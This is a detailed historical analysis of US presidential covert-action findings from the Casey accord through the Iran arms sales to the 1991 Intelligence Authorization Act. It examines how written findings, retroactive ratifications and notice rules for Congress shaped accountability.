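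According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reportedly Got 'License to Kill' Terrorists*, the solution was a provision in the finding that actions taken in good faith as part of an approved operation "must be and are deemed" to be lawful. The words "must be" require officers to obey the law, but "are deemed" excuses them in advance. Casey and others at the CIA wanted such language to protect their officers. Some lawyers and officials feared that it conflicted with the assassination ban, and the words "must be" partly satisfied them. One source thought the language "enough for any lawyer to drive a truck through". The nickname "license to kill" also appears in the title of a folder belonging to Arthur Culvahouse, who later became White House counsel. The folder is listed in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction*.

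So in this case writing the authorization down did make officials stop and argue, and the argument changed the text. But each side could read the new text its own way. An officer later accused of taking part in an assassination could have defended himself with a document, signed by the President before the event, under which his actions were lawful. The signature and the early date, which normally make a record trustworthy, would have strengthened his excuse.

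The newspaper's sources said that officials did not tell the intelligence committees about the critical wording. In March 1985 a car bomb in Beirut killed more than 80 people near the home of Mohammed Hussein Fadlallah, a Hezbollah leader, who survived. The sources said the bombers were Lebanese intelligence officers whom the Americans had considered using under the finding. Casey, impatient with his own agency, had asked Saudi Arabia to pay for the attack and organize it "off the books". If that is right, Casey bypassed the findings process even though this finding was so permissive, because he could get what he wanted faster that way.

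Reagan rescinded the finding on April 10. The committees obtained its wording only after the Washington Post reported the story the following month, by which time the CIA could assure them that the finding no longer applied. In June hijackers seized TWA Flight 847, and on August 11 Reagan signed a new finding with similar good-faith language. This time officials briefed the committees promptly. Members kept asking about the good-faith clause, and a finding of May 12, 1986, omitted it.

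The questions may have contributed to that, but the Los Angeles Times does not give a reason, and the clause had remained for nine months after they were asked. The newspaper could not establish that anyone had died as a result of either finding.

### The Casey accord and Directive 159

The mining had meanwhile forced Casey to make written promises. On June 6, 1984, he and Goldwater signed an agreement, later called the Casey accord, that listed the kinds of changes to ongoing operations that the CIA would have to report to the Senate committee. The CIA would report these changes "as soon as practicable and prior to implementation of the actual activity". It also agreed to create a mechanism for supplying the information and to review current operations with the committee periodically.

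The agreement addressed a gap in the 1980 act. The act was clear enough about new operations, but a finding could stay in force for years while officials added methods that nobody had mentioned when the President signed it. But the agreement was informal, involved only one committee of one house, and depended on the CIA to recognize and disclose reportable changes.

In June 1986 the committee's leaders reviewed the arrangement with Casey and agreed that it seemed to be working well. They added a promise of advance notice whenever the CIA was to supply significant military equipment for the first time in an existing operation, even if the President did not have to approve it. Casey had by then spent five months keeping from them a finding that authorized the transfer of missiles to Iran.

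Reagan reformed the process himself on January 18, 1985, when he issued National Security Decision Directive 159, which required him to approve every finding in writing. The White House also confirmed that agencies other than the CIA needed a finding for covert action, which Hughes-Ryan had not required. Findings lasted until the President cancelled them, but his senior advisers had to review every program each year and get his agreement to continue it. The Attorney General and the budget director had to receive the final draft of a finding at least three full days before those advisers considered it.

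The directive does not mention Nicaragua, but several of its terms would have applied to the mining. A plan to send CIA officers against foreign ports would surely have been a big enough change to need a Memorandum of Notification. A memorandum could not exceed the limits in the original finding, so the CIA would have needed a new finding if the old one ruled out American participation. If another department's substantial support was essential to an operation, the finding or memorandum had to describe that support.

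These rules would have given investigators a much better record inside the executive branch, but they did less for Congress. The committees were to receive an unsigned, undated summary instead of the Memorandum of Notification and the paper that set out an operation's scope. The officials who wrote the directive reasoned that the agreed procedures allowed them to notify Congress orally. A committee member who suspected that an operation no longer matched its finding would have had no signed text to compare it with.

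The directive also put findings and related papers into a special access category with its own code word, VEIL. Officials had to number every copy, and each senior adviser could name only one person in his department to handle the subject. These rules were meant to prevent leaks, an understandable aim after Nicaragua, but they reduced the number of people who might notice that an operation had no finding.

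The directive required a finding to authorize each operation, but it did not expressly forbid the President to sign one afterwards, and it made no provision for emergencies. It also did not require the finding to give reasons beyond the old formula that the operation was important to national security. In November 1985, ten months after Reagan issued the directive, the CIA helped fly a shipment of arms to Iran without a finding.

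## 1985 to 1987: the Iran arms sales and their late, rewritten and destroyed findings

Israel sent Iran 504 American-made TOW antitank missiles in two shipments, in August and September 1985, before the CIA helped with the November shipment. In return, the Iranians were meant to get their allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The captors released one, Benjamin Weir, on the day of the second shipment. Neither of the first two shipments had a finding, and Reagan and his aides never agreed on whether he had approved them orally.

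Robert McFarlane, the national security advisor, said that he briefed Reagan on Israel's proposal in early August and that Reagan approved it. The exact date is uncertain. A chronology in the abridged report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988) dates the briefing to August 6, while the Los Angeles Times (1987) described a White House meeting about the proposal on August 8. Reagan first told the Tower Board, an inquiry he had set up under former Senator John Tower, that he had approved the shipments, then that he had not, and finally that he did not know. *Iran-Contra Affair* notes that his top advisers also disagreed about whether he had.

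A dated finding signed by the president would have settled the question, and Directive 159 had required him to approve findings in writing since January 1985. Officials may not have considered a sale by Israel an American covert operation. If so, John Poindexter, McFarlane's deputy and later his successor, seems to have thought differently by January 1986, when he jotted down "Covert Finding - already pregnant for 500". He testified that "500" meant the missiles Israel had already shipped.

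### The flight that had no finding

In November Israel was to send 80 HAWK antiaircraft missiles to Iran through Portugal. The Portuguese government thought the plan contradicted both declared American policy and Portugal's own. It asked for a diplomatic note giving the cargo and the route, and stating that the purpose was to free hostages. The Americans refused to write one, apparently because they did not want a formal record, and they lost the route. Here a demand for written reasons did stop officials from using a route, though the demand came from a foreign government and delayed them by only a day or so.

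Oliver North, the NSC staff member running the operation, had already asked a CIA officer, Duane Clarridge, for help. Clarridge's colleagues found a Boeing 707 belonging to an airline the CIA secretly owned. On November 24 it flew 18 of the missiles from Tel Aviv to Tehran, stopping in Cyprus and crossing Turkey. The planners had agreed to say the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. The CIA's local chief told Turkish officials that story, but the airline told them by telex that the plane was carrying medical supplies, and the pilot told them it was carrying military equipment. Reagan knew before the flight that the cargo was missiles and that the oil story was false, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair.

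John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, heard about the plane at seven the next morning from a subordinate, who told him it had carried oil supplies. McMahon swore and said, "we can't do that without a Finding." He testified that he "didn't care what was on that airplane", because the CIA had no authority to lend the plane, whatever its cargo. He told the operations staff to do nothing more until they had a finding. He also called Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, and by his own account asked for a finding that would be "retroactive to cover that flight". Sporkin remembered only being asked to look into the law.

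McMahon's refusal is evidence that a rule about paperwork can make an official stop cooperating. It is harder to say how much his refusal stopped in this case. The Iranians rejected the missiles within days because they were the wrong model, which would have interrupted the flights anyway, and on December 3 Clarridge was still telling CIA stations abroad to expect aircraft the following week. The Justice Department lawyer Cinquegrana, in *Dancing in the Dark*, cites the delay in seeking a finding as an example of how hard officials found it to tell when the covert action rules applied. That was difficult in borderline cases, but McMahon had no trouble with this one. Two days before he learned of the flight, he had told the same subordinate that without a finding the CIA could only pass messages for the White House.

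### The CIA's protective finding

On November 25, Sporkin dictated a draft under which the CIA would provide transport, communications and other support to "private parties" who were trying to free the hostages. The draft also allowed "certain foreign materiel and munitions" to go to the Government of Iran, which was "taking steps to facilitate the release". The CIA's director was not to brief Congress until Reagan told him to. The last sentence declared that "all prior actions" by US officials in the effort "are hereby ratified".

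A ratification probably could not do what McMahon wanted. Hughes-Ryan required the finding to come before the spending, and by November 25 the flight had already taken place. But the ratifying sentence applied to all US officials, gave no dates and named no shipment, so it could also have covered anything anyone had approved in August.

CIA director William Casey delivered the draft to Poindexter on November 26 and recommended that Reagan sign it. For more than a week, Casey, McMahon and a third CIA official kept asking whether Reagan had signed it. Poindexter testified that he put it in front of Reagan at the daily briefing on December 5, without the usual review by other departments, and that Reagan signed it. Poindexter's notes of the briefing refer to the finding. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, was in the room but said that he had "racked" his brains and could not remember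 it.

Nobody made a copy of the finding, although Directive 159 provided for one to go to the agency carrying out the operation. McMahon told the investigators that he knew of no other case in which the CIA had not received its copy. The people who most wanted the document therefore had only their own unsigned draft and Poindexter's assurances.

Poindexter later dismissed the finding as something the CIA had prepared as "what we call a CYA", short for "cover your ass", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*. He had reason to belittle it, because he had to explain why he had torn it up. But McMahon's own testimony supports that description. McMahon wanted the finding because his agency had already done something he believed was illegal.

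That motive probably made the text more candid. A ratification protects officials only for the acts it covers, so a lawyer who drafts one has to describe roughly what his clients did. CIA officers had told Sporkin that the plane carried missiles and that the purpose was to free hostages, and his draft links the two. Someone writing to persuade Congress or the voters would have had good reason to state that link less directly. Sporkin's draft was less accurate about the participants, since its "private parties" included the government of Israel and a member of the President's staff.

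The December finding could not have improved the decision to send the HAWKs, because Reagan signed it eleven days after the plane took off, but it might have prompted some thought about the next sale. Poindexter testified that "there really wasn't a forward-looking aspect" to it. That is hard to reconcile with the finding's text, which allowed further arms to go to Iran and fairly described a plan North had sent him on December 4. Under the plan's timetable, reprinted in *Iran-Contra Affair*, Iran would first receive 300 TOWs for one American hostage, then another 300 ten hours later for a second. Within a day, Iran would have 3,300 TOWs and 50 HAWKs, and five Americans and a French hostage would be free.

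### December 7: the meeting that did not hear about it

Two days after signing the finding, Reagan discussed the Iran sales with his senior advisers at the White House. Secretary of State George Shultz said the sales would "negate the whole policy" of refusing deals with terrorists. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger argued they would break both the American arms embargo on Iran and the Arms Export Control Act, the law on what foreign buyers may do with American weapons. McMahon, standing in for Casey, doubted there were any moderates in Iran to deal with, since Khomeini had "slaughtered" most of them.

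A draft finding is supposed to bring out these arguments before the President signs. Reagan heard them afterward, and most of the people making them did not know he had signed. Poindexter had briefed Shultz on the Iran sales by telephone on December 5 but did not mention the finding. McMahon knew about it because his staff had discussed its signing at a CIA meeting that same day. But according to *Iran-Contra Affair*, both McMahon and Weinberger testified that nobody at the White House meeting mentioned the finding or the November flight.

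The advisers also left with different ideas of what Reagan had decided. Weinberger told his military aide that "this baby had been strangled in its cradle". McFarlane thought Reagan had reluctantly agreed to stop selling arms, at least until McFarlane had met the Iranians' go-between in London. Poindexter thought Reagan wanted to keep trying everything, and McMahon thought he had decided nothing. Directive 159 provided for written minutes when the President's advisers reviewed a covert action, but this was an informal Saturday meeting, and the investigators had to rely on what each man remembered.

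### Rewriting the reason in January

On January 2, 1986, the Israeli official Amiram Nir brought Poindexter and North a new plan. Israel would sell Iran 4,000 TOWs, and all five American hostages would come home after the first 500. That same day, North asked Sporkin for a new finding and told him it should reflect "a broader concept" of relations with Iran.

A CIA lawyer who knew nothing of the December finding wrote the first draft, which authorized arms for Iran. Sporkin revised it, and North wrote his own version. None of the three versions mentioned the hostages. When Sporkin and North met Casey at his house on January 5, Sporkin said the omission bothered him. By his account, North answered that the State Department wanted the hostages left out because a "hostage-for-arms shipment" would not "look right". Sporkin said the hostages were a "very important element" and "ought to be in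 there". Casey agreed, and the draft then listed the hostages' release as the last of three purposes.

Sporkin presents himself as the honest participant, but the drafts support his account, since *Iran-Contra Affair* confirms that they did not mention the hostages. North's explanation is less convincing, because Shultz objected to the trade itself and later testified that he did not know Reagan had approved the sale. It is therefore unclear when his department could have asked for different wording.

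On January 6 Poindexter showed Reagan the draft as a proposal for discussion. Reagan read it and, not realizing that it was only a proposal, signed it. When the full National Security Council debated the plan the next day, Shultz and Weinberger objected again, and nobody told them that Reagan had already signed. To Shultz, the lack of opposition from the others "almost seemed unreal", and he left the meeting "puzzled, distressed".

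Legal review changed the operation over the next ten days. CIA lawyers concluded that Israel could not lawfully sell its American missiles to Iran without notice to Congress. North wanted a retired general, Richard Secord, to buy missiles from the Pentagon as a CIA "agent" while the CIA stayed out of it. One of Sporkin's lawyers refused to endorse this "despite repeated urgings", and wrote a memorandum for the record saying so. The planners ended up with a direct sale, in which the CIA would buy the missiles from the Pentagon and pass them to Iran through Secord. This answered the lawyers' objections, but it made the United States the seller and let Secord collect Iran's payments.

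Reagan signed the final finding on January 17. He did not read the accompanying memorandum, which North had written and Poindexter had signed. Poindexter briefed him from it and marked Reagan's approval on it for him. The memorandum recorded that Shultz and Weinberger opposed the plan. It also relayed Israel's fear that Iran was losing ground in its war with Iraq. Shultz, Weinberger and McMahon all testified that American intelligence did not support that assessment.

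### New thinking or a better-looking reason

The two findings, signed six weeks apart, describe the operation very differently. The December column follows the CIA's draft, and the January column follows the text the Los Angeles Times printed.

| | December 5, 1985 | January 17, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Release of Americans held hostage in the Middle East | A more moderate government in Iran; intelligence on Iran's intentions; release of the hostages in Beirut and prevention of more terrorism |
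| Who could get arms | The Government of Iran | "Moderate elements within and outside the Government of Iran" |
| Earlier actions | Ratified | No mention |
| Notice to Congress | None until the President directs it | None until the President directs it |
| Condition for stopping | None | The moderates abandon their goals and misuse the arms |

The wider aims dated from before January. McFarlane had asked for a review of policy towards Iran in August 1984, and in June 1985 his staff circulated a draft directive proposing a new approach. Weinberger wrote on it, "This is almost too absurd to comment on." Shultz, who opposed the sales, thought that in December Reagan was interested in the opening to Iran as well as worried about the hostages. Poindexter therefore had some grounds for saying that the December finding had left out part of the policy.

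But the memorandum that accompanied the January finding contains a different condition for stopping the sales. If Iran did not free all the hostages after the first 1,000 missiles, "further transfers would cease." You would expect that condition in a trade, whereas the finding made the sales depend on whether Iranian moderates stayed moderate. Other working papers also suggest a trade. A note updating Casey on January 13 called the plan the "TOW for Hostage deal". North wrote "Try to get results by State of Union" in his notes because he hoped that Reagan could announce the hostages' freedom in his annual address to Congress, a goal that is not among the finding's three purposes.

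So the January finding probably records an aim that some officials sincerely held, but places it ahead of the one that determined the terms and timing of the sales. Neither condition stopped the transfers. David Jacobsen, one of the hostages, was held until November 1986. The Defense Department still transferred 2,008 TOWs and 3,976 HAWK spare parts to the CIA under the finding, according to Iran Watch's *Report to the Chairman, Senate and House Select Committees Investigating Iran Arms* (1987).

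The January finding did not ratify past sales. In it, Reagan found that an operation "is important" and stated what the government "will" do. Some press accounts nonetheless called it retroactive, including the Los Angeles Times, which introduced the text by describing it as having "retroactively authorized" the sales. The mistake is understandable, because the White House released this finding in January 1987, months before the public learned of the December one. The distinction matters for the November flight because only the December finding purported to cover it. If Reagan never signed that finding, as the White House later maintained, the flight had no authorization of any kind.

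### Ten months without notice, and a diversion without a finding

Sporkin had suggested telling only the four committee leaders in the Gang of Eight, once the operation had succeeded. Reagan instead ordered that Congress not be told, and the committees heard nothing for about ten months, until a Lebanese weekly broke the story in early November 1986. The administration later argued that the law allowed it to withhold notice.

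Poindexter kept the findings from most of the government too. He kept all three in a single envelope, including the one Reagan had signed by mistake. In January he let three CIA officials see the final version. Weinberger had to supply the missiles but testified that he did not know there was a finding. Meanwhile, Iranian officials knew about the sales, and so did Manucher Ghorbanifar, the Iranian go-between, who had just lied on 13 of 15 questions in a CIA polygraph test. The congressional majority concluded that the White House staff were less worried about security than about outrage from their colleagues and Congress.

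No finding covered the use of the profits. Iran paid far more for the missiles than the Pentagon charged, and North used part of the difference to support the contras while Congress barred military aid to them. Poindexter testified that he approved this in February 1986 and "made a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", to give him "future deniability". The Church Committee had declared ten years earlier that Presidents could no longer rely on plausible denial, but Poindexter restored it by keeping the most damaging part of the operation out of anything Reagan signed.

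Whether the contras were already a motive in January is disputed. According to an Israeli official's notes, written on December 12, North said on December 6 that he wanted to use the profits in Nicaragua. *Minority Report*, the dissent by Cheney, Broomfield and other Republican members of the committees, objects that the notes were unsworn and possibly self-serving. It adds that nobody above North had heard of the idea before Reagan signed, so the idea cannot have influenced Reagan. That is probably right, but North may already have had the contras in mind, since on January 9 he wrote down a plan for dividing the first $10 million from Iran that set aside $2.5 million for "Ops". He testified that this meant joint operations with Israel. He also drafted the memorandum for Reagan, which did not mention any use of the profits.

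The record is also incomplete on what Casey knew. North testified that Casey knew of the diversion and liked it. In January 1987 the CIA insisted that he had heard only "speculation" about it before late November 1986 (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Casey was too ill to testify from December 1986 until his death in May 1987, so the investigating committees could not question him about it. North also said he had sent Poindexter five or six memoranda seeking Reagan's approval for the diversion. Poindexter did not remember any, and investigators found one.

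### November 1986: false accounts and a torn page

Once the story was out, officials tried to hide how early they had known about the HAWKs. On November 20 they met in Poindexter's office to prepare Casey's testimony to the intelligence committees. *Iran-Contra Affair* reports that the CIA brought a paragraph stating that it had been told the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. Poindexter had told Reagan about the shipment on the morning after the flight, but Reagan and Attorney General Edwin Meese told the public that Reagan had not learned of it until February 1986. Regan explained the error by saying that preparing for the press conference had "sort of confused the presidential mind".

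The December finding could have refuted this story, because Reagan could hardly have first heard of the effort in February if he had ratified it in December. The text did not mention HAWKs, so a defender might have said that Reagan signed without knowing which "prior actions" he was ratifying, but would still have had to explain the word "munitions".

Shultz, however, remembered that McFarlane had told him about the HAWKs at the time, and on November 21 Reagan authorized Meese to sort out the conflicting accounts. Meese called Poindexter early that afternoon to ask for the relevant papers. Later that day Poindexter's military assistant, Paul Thompson, brought in the envelope. Poindexter recalled him taking out the December finding and saying that "they'll have a field day with this". Poindexter read the finding, tore it up and put the pieces in the burn basket behind his desk. North was there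 and later testified that he saw him do it.

Poindexter said he had forgotten the finding existed and that he destroyed it to spare Reagan "significant political embarrassment", because it made the initiative look like a trade of arms for hostages. The congressional investigators pointed out that it was also evidence of the early knowledge he and others were trying to conceal. On either explanation, he thought the finding was specific enough to contradict what the administration was saying. The finding had not stopped officials from making those statements, and because there was only one signed copy, Poindexter could destroy the evidence against them by himself in a few seconds.

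Poindexter may have intended to remove more, but the CIA still had its draft and gave it to the investigators. They therefore had the finding's wording, but not the signature or the date. Reagan said he could not recall signing it, and the main evidence that he did is Poindexter's testimony and briefing notes.

For months the investigators did not know that a signed version had existed. Thompson told them in April 1987 that he had never seen such a finding and that it sounded as if it "didn't go anywhere". In May Poindexter, testifying under a grant of immunity, revealed that he had destroyed it. In June Thompson remembered watching Poindexter rip up a document, though not which one, and in July he agreed that it had been the finding of late 1985. *Paul B. Thompson* describes these changes in his account. It is a chapter of the final report by Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel whom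 a court had appointed in December 1986 to investigate possible crimes. Walsh thought he had strong evidence of false statements and obstruction by Thompson but decided not to prosecute him.

White House lawyers were still working on the unsigned draft that summer. A Reagan Library folder on the draft's legal implications lists a memorandum dated July 15, 1987, the day Poindexter described the destruction on national television. When an archivist processed the folder in 2014, the memorandum was still classified.

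The White House published the January finding, by contrast. Anyone who had only the papers officials chose to keep and release would have concluded that Reagan sold missiles mainly to encourage moderates in Iran.

### Notes that nobody wrote for the file

Reagan's public explanation kept changing through 1987. In a televised speech on March 4 he said that "a strategic opening to Iran" had "deteriorated, in its implementation, into trading arms for hostages". On October 2 he told an interviewer, "It was not trading arms for hostages." By then the committees had the text of the December finding, and Poindexter had testified that Reagan signed it, but this does not seem to have stopped him from denying the trade. The March version was closer to the truth, but it still had the order partly wrong, because the first finding he signed already described a plain trade.

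Investigators reconstructed much of the affair from records that people had made for their own use. North and Poindexter had exchanged messages on an early White House computer system. Poindexter deleted his and assumed North had done the same, but North had apparently used the wrong method, which is why many of the messages quoted in the hearings survived. The CIA turned over 78 cables about the November flight, but two others were missing. According to several witnesses, a CIA officer in Portugal had told Clarridge in one of the missing cables that the cargo was missiles. Reagan's diary entry for January 17 reads "I agreed to sell TOWs to Iran" and does not mention moderates.

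Weinberger also took handwritten notes. An online encyclopedia article, also called *Iran-Contra Affair*, cites his notes of the December 7 meeting as evidence that Reagan knew about the missile sales and the plans for releasing hostages. In them, Reagan says that he could answer a charge of illegality but not the charge that he had passed up a chance to free the hostages. Shultz had given Congress much the same account from memory in 1987. The notes are better evidence of what moved Reagan than any of the findings, partly because Weinberger opposed the sale and was not trying to justify it.

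Notes like these also had a weakness, because the people who held them could keep quiet about them. Walsh's investigators obtained Weinberger's notes only after the congressional inquiry was over. Walsh concluded that several officials had deliberately withheld large volumes of relevant papers from the period, according to the summary of his report in North Carolina State University's *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*. The emptywheel blog post *The Lessons of Iran-Contra 2.0* reports that Christian Mixter, one of Walsh's staff lawyers, established that Reagan had been "briefed in advance" on each missile sale but thought it would be difficult to prosecute him. In 1989 senators noticed that North's trial had revealed six NSC documents relevant to their own investigation. They asked the Senate Intelligence Committee to find out why four of the six had apparently never reached them.

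## 1986 to 1991: how findings came to be required in writing by law

Reagan kept the Iran finding from Congress for ten months, and in December 1986 his Justice Department argued that this had been legal. The 1980 act allowed late notice "in a timely fashion" without defining the phrase. Charles Cooper, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, proposed a definition in a memorandum of December 17. The dispute over his definition lasted more than four years and shaped the statute that finally required findings to be in writing.

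### The case for letting the President choose the moment

Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi quote the core of Cooper's opinion. He thought that a President could withhold notice at least until an operation "has progressed to a point when disclosure will not threaten its success", and that the President had "virtually unfettered discretion" to decide when that was.

Cooper explained the constitutional basis a year later, at hearings published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight Legislation* (1988). He argued that the President's executive power under the Constitution makes him the country's representative abroad, and that some of that work belongs to him alone. The Senate can reject a treaty, for example, but the President decides what to negotiate. Cooper believed that some covert operations also belong to the President alone, and that no statute can make him report them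 on a schedule. He pointed out that George Washington had refused to give the House papers about the Jay Treaty with Britain, and that James Madison, then a member of the House, had defended the President's right to withhold them. Cooper also relied on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

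William Barr, who succeeded Cooper in 1989, defended the opinion on practical grounds. He wrote in a draft letter that a President could delay notice when disclosure might put American lives at risk. If the CIA needed ten days to smuggle three agents out of a hostile capital, for example, a two-day deadline would mean telling members of Congress while the agents were still in hiding, and any one of them might reveal the escape. Barr accepted that the President would have to inform Congress once the need for secrecy had passed.

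This version is more persuasive than Cooper's, because the danger to the agents ends when they get out. Cooper tied the delay to the success of the operation, and an operation that keeps failing may never reach the point where disclosure is harmless. Americans were still captive in Lebanon when the arms sales to Iran became public, so by Cooper's test Reagan might not have had to notify Congress even then.

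### Cohen's question and the case for a deadline

William Cohen, the Republican vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wanted a fixed limit of 48 hours for the President to notify Congress of a covert operation. He asked Cooper how senators were "to know that it's a proper exercise of his exclusive powers" if nobody told them about the operation. Under Cooper's theory, the President would decide both whether an operation fell within his exclusive powers and whether to tell Congress about it. A written finding would not solve this, because a committee can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists.

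Louis Stokes, who chaired the House intelligence committee, argued that Congress had originally meant to allow very little delay in notifying the committees. He quoted Senator Inouye, who said in 1980 that he could imagine almost no reason for withholding prior notice except a lack of time. Stokes thought 48 hours was enough for any emergency. He added that the committees stand in for the public debate that other foreign policy decisions receive, and that they cannot do this if they don't know about an operation.

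Matthew McHugh, who ran the House committee's work on legislation, treated urgency and secrecy as separate problems. He argued that a President with no time to consult anyone should act and report within two days. If the President had time but the operation was unusually sensitive, the law already let him tell only the Gang of Eight. I think this would be the best answer to Barr if one could count on the eight to keep quiet.

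Anyone who doubts that would have to explain why eight congressional leaders are a greater risk than the people who already know the secret. In the Iran case, those people included Iranian officials and their go-between.

John McMahon, the CIA deputy director who had refused to go on without a finding in November 1985, supported the 48-hour rule in all circumstances. He told the senators that their committee had to be a partner in the intelligence program, "particularly since it holds the purse strings". Other intelligence chiefs disagreed. William Colby and Stansfield Turner had praised consultation with Congress but opposed the House version of the bill. William Webster, who became CIA director in 1987, warned that a strict legal rule would only create tension between the branches for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

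The constitutional argument was largely about how strongly *Curtiss-Wright* supported the President's position. Senator Arlen Specter pointed out that the President in that case had been acting on a resolution of Congress, so the case was weak support for a President who wanted to defy Congress. He preferred the steel seizure case of 1952, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is "at its lowest ebb" when a President acts against the will of Congress. Cooper conceded that the earlier President had acted with Congress's support, but thought the Court had still described the President's powers correctly. McHugh reported that three law professors his subcommittee had consulted saw no constitutional problem with a 48-hour limit. Specter seems to have had the stronger argument, although neither case was about telling Congress of secret operations.

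### Reagan's letter and Directive 286

Reagan offered the committees much of what they wanted, but as a promise rather than a law. In a letter of August 7, 1987, he pledged that findings would be in writing except in extreme emergencies. In those cases, officials would record his oral approval when he gave it, and he would sign a written finding within two working days. No finding would approve an operation retroactively. He would also notify Congress within two working days of an operation's start "in all but the most exceptional circumstances".

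The White House put these promises into National Security Decision Directive 286 that October. The directive barred the NSC staff from conducting covert operations, which North had done. It required each finding to come with a statement of the actions authorized, the resources, the participating agencies and the risks. The statement also had to indicate, as far as protecting sources allowed, whether private individuals or foreign governments would play a significant part.

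The directive's rules on delayed notice might have satisfied Barr. If the President held back notice for more than two working days, officials had to write down the grounds, and his senior advisers had to reconsider the delay at least every ten days. In the smuggling example, they would have to ask by the tenth day whether the agents were still in danger. But these advisers all worked for the President, and he could direct otherwise in writing.

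Specter thought that Reagan's letter had left the committee "farther behind" than before. In his view, senators who accepted an exception for extraordinary circumstances would be conceding that Reagan had been entitled to keep quiet about Iran. Cohen objected that the new rules did not bind later Presidents, or even Reagan, who could waive them in secret. He could point to a recent case in which the CIA flew missiles to Iran without a finding, ten months after Reagan's own directive began requiring written approval.

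A statute might not have bound Reagan either. When he signed an intelligence authorization act on December 2, 1987, he appeared to tell the Attorney General, in his signing statement, to disregard one of its provisions as unconstitutional. Cohen said the committee had written the provision to suit the administration. Cooper apologized for failing to raise the objection earlier, and Reagan wrote to Cohen that he had never meant anyone to disregard "valid Federal law", which left open who would decide whether a law was valid.

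### The 48-hour bill and the letter that replaced it

Cohen's bill reached the Senate floor in March 1988. Senator James McClure proposed a compromise under which the President would report within 48 hours that an operation had started but could withhold the details until later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Kills Covert Action Initiative*. This would have partly answered Cohen's question, since Congress would at least have known there was something to ask about. The Senate rejected the compromise by 65 votes to 23.

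The Senate passed the bill on March 15 by 71 votes to 19. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi give the vote as 79 to 19, but the Congressional Record and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Tight Curbs on Covert Actions* both have 71. The administration threatened a veto. The House intelligence committee approved a similar bill in May, according to another Los Angeles Times report, but the full House never passed one.

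In April 1989 Cohen told the new President, George H. W. Bush, that he would drop the 48-hour limit if the administration agreed that "timely" meant "within a few days" and withdrew Cooper's opinion. Otherwise he would target the CIA's contingency reserve. In July the Senate committee voted unanimously to bar the CIA from spending the reserve on any operation that the President had not reported in advance.

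Barr answered that Congress could not use its control of money to take over powers the Constitution gives the President. Cooper had made the same argument in 1987, saying that Congress pays for the army but cannot make the money conditional on letting a committee direct the troops. He was surely right about directing troops, but hearing about an operation is very different from running it. Barr's stronger objection was that Cohen's ban made no exceptions, even for an operation too urgent or dangerous to report beforehand. Dick Cheney, now Secretary of Defense, urged Bush to threaten a veto, warning that the presidency would otherwise lose "a vital capability it needs to protect the Nation".

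Bush instead gave the committees a letter saying that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and notice "within a few days" in the rest. If he waited longer, he wrote, he would be relying on his constitutional authority. The letter included the "few days" wording Cohen wanted but kept the exception Cohen had been trying to remove.

### A veto over one sentence

In October 1990 both houses passed an intelligence bill for fiscal 1991 with new rules on findings. The administration had indicated that Bush would sign it. On November 30, after Congress had adjourned, he announced that he would not. This pocket veto killed the bill, and Congress had no chance to override it.

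The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) attributes Bush's veto mainly to a sentence that treated any US request for a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action. Under that sentence, the request would have needed a finding and a report to Congress. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi link the veto to the fiscal 1990 bill and attribute it to Cheney's advice about the contingency reserve, but Cheney was writing about an earlier bill.

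Bush thought the sentence was so vague that diplomats might not know which conversations counted as requests, and foreign governments might avoid some subjects. The committee chairmen had written to him the day before that they did not mean to cover preliminary talks about whether a government was willing to help. Bush also raised two lesser concerns, about the explanation of "timely" notice that accompanied the bill and about whether the definition of covert action might include traditional military missions.

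Congress changed the sentence. The committee explained that, under the revised bill, an outside party was acting for the United States if American personnel gave it direction and assistance, or if the government gave it significant money or material. A foreign government that used its own people and money as a favor to the United States would seem to fall outside this definition. If the newspaper's sources were right about the 1985 Beirut car bomb, Casey asked Saudi Arabia for such a favor.

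The House passed the revised bill on July 31, 1991. Four members voted against it, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), they objected to the size and secrecy of the intelligence budget. Bush signed it on August 14.

### The conditions for a finding, and the failures behind them

The Act repealed Hughes-Ryan, which had required findings only for CIA operations, and required them for covert action by any part of the government, including the President's own office. An operation still had to be important to national security, but it now also had to be necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted officials to think these objectives through before approval, so that they were "not contrived after the fact".

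Requiring identifiable objectives is a direct attempt to prevent later rationalization, but it would not have ruled out the January 1986 finding on Iran, because all three of that finding's objectives were identifiable.

The Act requires every finding to be in writing. The committee wanted to stop subordinates from claiming an oral approval that nobody could verify. McFarlane had claimed one for the first Israeli shipments.

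The Act allows oral approval in an emergency, but officials must turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The Act sets no 48-hour limit for notifying Congress. Under the written-finding deadline, the HAWK flight of November 24, 1985, would have required a finding by November 26. Poindexter said that Reagan signed one on December 5.

That finding would have been useless anyway, because the Act does not let a finding authorize anything that has already happened. An official in McMahon's position can no longer ask for a signature to authorize a flight that has already taken place. The Act instead requires the President to ensure that the committees hear about illegal intelligence activities and any corrective action. This is a better remedy in theory, but it gives officials less reason to be as frank as Sporkin was in his protective draft.

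A finding must also name each government agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it. Routine help, such as refueling an aircraft, does not count. If the Act had been in force, Weinberger could have asked to see where the finding named his department before he supplied the missiles.

The rule for outsiders is looser. A finding must state whether the President expects to use third parties in a significant way, but need not name them. Cohen had originally wanted the names included so that cabinet members would know who was working for the government. He accepted that foreign governments might not want to appear in a finding, and was open to giving the names to the committees separately. Under this rule, a finding on the Iran sales could have mentioned third parties without naming Israel or Richard Secord.

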